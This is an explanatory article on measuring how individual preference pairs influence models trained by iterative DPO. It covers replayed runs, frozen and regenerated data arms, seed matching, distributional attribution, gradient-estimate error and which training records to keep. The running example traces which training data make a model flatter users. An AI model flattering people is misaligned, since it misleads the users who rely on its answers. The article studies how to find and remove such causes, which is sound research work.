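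Before removing any data, the developer should replay the original run from its records and check that this produces the same model. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, did this for online training with a close relative of the DPO loss. They saved every batch, trained a fresh copy of the starting model on the same batches in the same order, and reproduced the online run apart from small numerical differences caused by the hardware. When they shuffled the same data, the model did clearly worse on three of four tasks. A frozen arm that lost the order of the batches could therefore show a large effect even if no data were removed.

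Another weakness of the frozen arm is that its model learns from data generated by a different model. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of game-playing agents on identical data in identical order, with only one agent in each pair choosing the moves. The passive agent generally learned much less. Passive learning could likewise cause part of the change in a frozen arm, whichever preference pairs the developer removed. The mismatch is probably mild after a small deletion, since Tang and colleagues found that a little shuffling did no harm. A sensible control is to remove an equal number of random preference pairs and freeze the data in the same way.

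### Can replay stand in for new data?

Rege (2026) proves in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* that replays alone cannot, in general, determine the regenerated-data effect, although they would avoid the work of generating new data. Replays show how an altered model learns from given data, but not how its data would have changed. Rege constructs learning problems that have the same result for every possible replay and the same probability for each original dataset, but different regenerated-data effects. The regenerated-data effect equals the average frozen-data effect plus a term for the shift in which later data the model encounters. In a two-round problem, Rege shows that this term can reverse the sign of the effect.

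Rege's result averages over all the later datasets that the unaltered loop might have produced. One recorded run supplies only one of them, so each repeat of the experiment needs its own unaltered run and a frozen run that replays the data from that unaltered run.

An exception is when the model affects later data only through its own choices, with known probabilities. Iterative DPO fits this description if the prompts and the judge are fixed. A developer could then average many unaltered runs, giving more weight to those whose responses the altered model would have been more likely to write. In practice, the weights would be so uneven that one or two runs would dominate the average. A round with 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts has 320,000 responses. If the deletion typically changes each response's log-probability by 0.01 in a random direction, the changes add up to about 5.7 over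 the round, which changes a run's weight by a factor of nearly 300.

Rege also shows that the gap between the two effects shrinks with the square of the learning rate, so halving the rate cuts the gap to about a quarter. This is encouraging for DPO, which uses small learning rates. But the theorem requires the policy's probabilities to stay away from 0 and 1, and a language model gives almost every possible response a probability close to 0.

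### The cost, and why one run per arm misleads

Three arms, ten random seeds and four rounds make $3 \times 10 \times 4 = 120$ rounds of training. The frozen and regenerated arms are identical until the end of round one, so they can share that round, which brings the total down to 110. With 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts, the unaltered and regenerated arms also have to generate about 19 million responses after round one. Testing a second group of suspect pairs adds only 70 rounds of training, because the unaltered runs are already there. (Restarted training with a fixed reference model needs no frozen arm if the pair appears only in round one, because its frozen-data effect is then zero. The cost falls to 80 rounds.)

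Each arm should be repeated because a single run can easily give the wrong answer. If the flattery rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 4.2 points. The frozen-data effect in the example is −2.3 points, so removing the pair would appear to *increase* flattery about 29 per cent of the time. With ten independent runs per arm, this would happen about 4 per cent of the time.

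*Distributional data attribution* makes this variation part of the question. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models and ask how removing an example changes that distribution. If $\mu_D$ is the distribution of models trained on dataset $D$, and $m$ is some measurement of a model, the influence of example $z$ is

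$$\text{DistInf}(z) = \Delta\big(m(\mu_D),\; m(\mu_{D\setminus z})\big)$$

Here $m(\mu_D)$ is the distribution of the measurement across runs, and $\Delta$ is any measure of how two distributions differ, such as the difference in means, the difference in variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the outcomes in one distribution would have to move to match the other. With ten runs per arm, a developer can compute the version of the Wasserstein distance that Mlodozeniec and colleagues use by sorting the outcomes in each arm, matching them in order, and taking the root mean square of the gaps. Chance alone makes this number positive, so the developer should compare it with the values obtained by randomly reassigning runs to arms.

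The choice of measure can change which example looks most important. In a small curve-fitting task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one data point shifted the average prediction most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made the predictions much less certain.

This matters for iterative DPO because a trait may become common in some runs and stay rare in others, as happened when Roe and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning experiments with new seeds. Suppose the rate of flattery reaches 60 per cent in half the runs and stays at 5 per cent in the rest. The average is 32.5 per cent, which is far from the rate in any run. The sensible measurement is then the share of runs in which flattery becomes common. Ten seeds are few for this purpose. If flattery became common in five of ten unaltered runs and two of ten altered ones, chance alone would produce a gap at least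 that large about a third of the time.

Averaging can also reveal effects that seem absent. Predictions of the effect of removing a single training example often have almost no correlation with the results of retraining, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a strong correlation when they averaged both the predictions and the results over many seeds. They conclude that leave-one-out effects are noisy rather than meaningless.

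An investigator doesn't always want the average, though. A developer asking why the model it released flatters people needs the effect on that particular model, which Ilyas and Engstrom set out to estimate. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that even the true effects vary between runs, depending on the model's initial weights and the composition of its batches, so a score is hard to trust without an estimate of its spread.

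In a loop, the developer therefore has to decide which randomness to vary. Keeping the random draws in round one fixed and changing only the later ones estimates the preference pair's effect given that first round, while changing the draws in every round estimates the effect the pair tends to have.

### What shared seeds can and can't do

Giving matching runs in two arms the same seeds can remove some of the noise, because an unusual sequence of batches then affects both. With $n$ matched pairs of runs, the standard error of the average difference is

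$$s\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\rho$ is the correlation between matched runs. For $s = 3$ and $n = 10$, the standard error is 1.34 points if the runs are unrelated and 0.6 if $\rho = 0.8$. Getting the same precision from unrelated runs would take 50 per arm.

Matching works best in the frozen arm, where the text and its order stay the same. Deleting a pair would disrupt the match, because every later pair would move up one place and some would land in different batches. Setting the pair's weight to zero keeps the other pairs in place.

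Even matched runs can diverge. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) slightly changed one network in each pair, then trained both with the same data order and no other randomness. When networks were trained from scratch, changing a single weight early in training was enough to make the pair reach different solutions. Pretrained models were orders of magnitude more stable, which is encouraging for DPO, but their stability varied a lot between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

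In the regenerated arm, shared seeds become much less useful once the responses differ, because the remaining random numbers no longer correspond to the same choices. If the altered model picks a different word once in every 1,000, a 300-word response has a 74 per cent chance of staying identical, but the chance that all 16 responses to a prompt stay identical is below 1 per cent. Training on the new responses moves the models further apart before the next round.

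Each response should at least have its own seed, determined by its prompt and its position among the candidates. Otherwise, one longer response could change the random numbers used for every response generated after it.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also compared fixed seeds with averaging in a practical task. They used influence functions to predict which training images were harmful, removed 5,000 of them, and retrained an image classifier. Accuracy improved when they chose the images separately for each seed, but it improved more when they chose the images that looked most harmful on average across ten seeds.

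### How far to trust an estimate without retraining

The three arms can also check an attribution method. A score that assumes fixed data should predict the difference between the frozen and unaltered arms, and one that includes the sampling effect should predict the difference between the regenerated and unaltered arms. But grading a method in general takes much more computation than checking one group of pairs. The retraining test by Liu and colleagues took 9,600 two-round reruns for each simulated robot, and nobody is likely to do the same with an 8-billion-parameter language model.

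Deng and colleagues sort the errors of methods that follow a training run into three sources:

- The formula may not match how training was done, including the optimizer, batches and learning-rate schedule.
- The formula treats the effect of a small change as a straight line.
- Computer arithmetic isn't perfectly repeatable.

The last of these turned out to be small. Replaying the training log removes the mismatches in batches and schedule, leaving the optimizer as the main one. Correcting for AdamW is difficult because it divides each update by a running average that depends on the square of the gradient, so removing an example also changes the size of later steps. Deng and colleagues therefore track the change through the optimizer's running averages as well as the weights.

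After that correction, most of the remaining error in a small digit classifier came from the linear approximation. For another image network, the corrected scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the true effects at the lowest learning rate and 0.09 at the highest. When few training steps remained, the scores ranked examples within a batch almost perfectly at every learning rate.

Several rounds of DPO are far from that favourable case. When Deng and colleagues used the scores to choose training examples for the digit classifier, looking 5 to 25 steps ahead worked best, depending on the learning rate. A single DPO round can have more than 300 steps. The best horizon for choosing data may differ from the best for explaining a model, but the comparison suggests caution about scores carried across four rounds.

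A developer can at least estimate which scores are least reliable. Deng and colleagues derive an error estimate from the original run alone, and in four tests on small image networks its correlation with the true size of the errors was between 0.83 and 0.89. They tested attribution itself on models of up to about a billion parameters, always with fixed later data, and leave reinforcement learning to future work. When the data are regenerated each round, the formula also fails to match the training because it assumes fixed data, and correcting for AdamW doesn't fix this.

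### Choosing what to remove

Anyone making a claim about influence also has to state what the developer removed. Rege treats the choice of this *unit of attribution* as separate from the choices of what happens to later data and which behaviour to measure. Larger units usually give a stronger signal but a less specific answer.

| Unit | How to test it | Likely signal | What a clear result would show |
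|---|---|---|---|
| Single pair | Set its weight to zero | Usually lost in the noise | That this comparison mattered |
| Group of prompts | Remove their pairs from one round or from all | Measurable if the pairs teach the same thing | That a topic or source mattered, but not which pairs |
| Whole round | Replace its pairs with an equal number of others | Often strong | When the model learned the behaviour, but not from what |
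| Judge | Use a different judge | Often strong, since it recurs every round | That the choice of judge mattered, but not which of its training examples |

Testing the influence of a round or a judge requires replacing it, because the training loop can't run normally without it. Dropping a whole round would also reduce the amount of training, so the result would combine the effect of less training with the effect of losing the round's content. A judge's measured effect always depends on which judge replaces it.

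A developer can search for the pairs responsible for an effect by starting with a large group and repeatedly halving it. This works if only a few pairs are responsible, because one half keeps nearly the whole effect. If the effect is spread evenly, each halving also halves the signal, and detecting half the signal takes four times as many runs. Ten seeds per arm become 40 after one halving and 160 after two, so the developer would probably have to stop at the level of a topic or data source.

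Gradient-based estimates have the opposite problem. In Deng and colleagues' formula, the error added at each step grows with the square of the change in the weights, while the estimate grows only in proportion to that change. Removing a larger group therefore makes the effect easier to see in retraining but harder for a linear estimate to predict. Agreement with retraining on large groups is reassuring, but disagreement doesn't prove that the scores for individual pairs are wrong.

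### What to save while the loop is running

Nobody can run these comparisons faithfully on an old model unless the developer kept the right records:

- **Checkpoints:** the policy at the start and end of every round, any separate reference model, and the optimizer's running averages if they carry over between rounds.
- **Responses:** every candidate for every prompt, including those the selection discarded, with their log-probabilities and the sampling settings.
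- **Judgements:** the exact judge version, its prompt, its raw scores, and the rules for breaking ties and dropping prompts.
- **Order and randomness:** the contents and order of every batch, the seeds for sampling, judging and training, and the software and hardware used.

The discarded responses are the easiest records to overlook, but they are among those that need the least storage. At 2,000 characters each, 320,000 responses take up about 0.64 gigabytes, while one checkpoint of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A developer needs to keep only the checkpoints from the ends of rounds, because they can recompute the weights for the steps in between from the batches and seeds.

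A developer may be unable to preserve a judge that runs on another company's servers. If the company changes or withdraws the model, the developer can still run the frozen arm with the saved labels, but the regenerated arm needs labels for responses that the original judge never saw. A developer who expects to investigate a loop later therefore has a good reason to use a judge whose weights it can keep.
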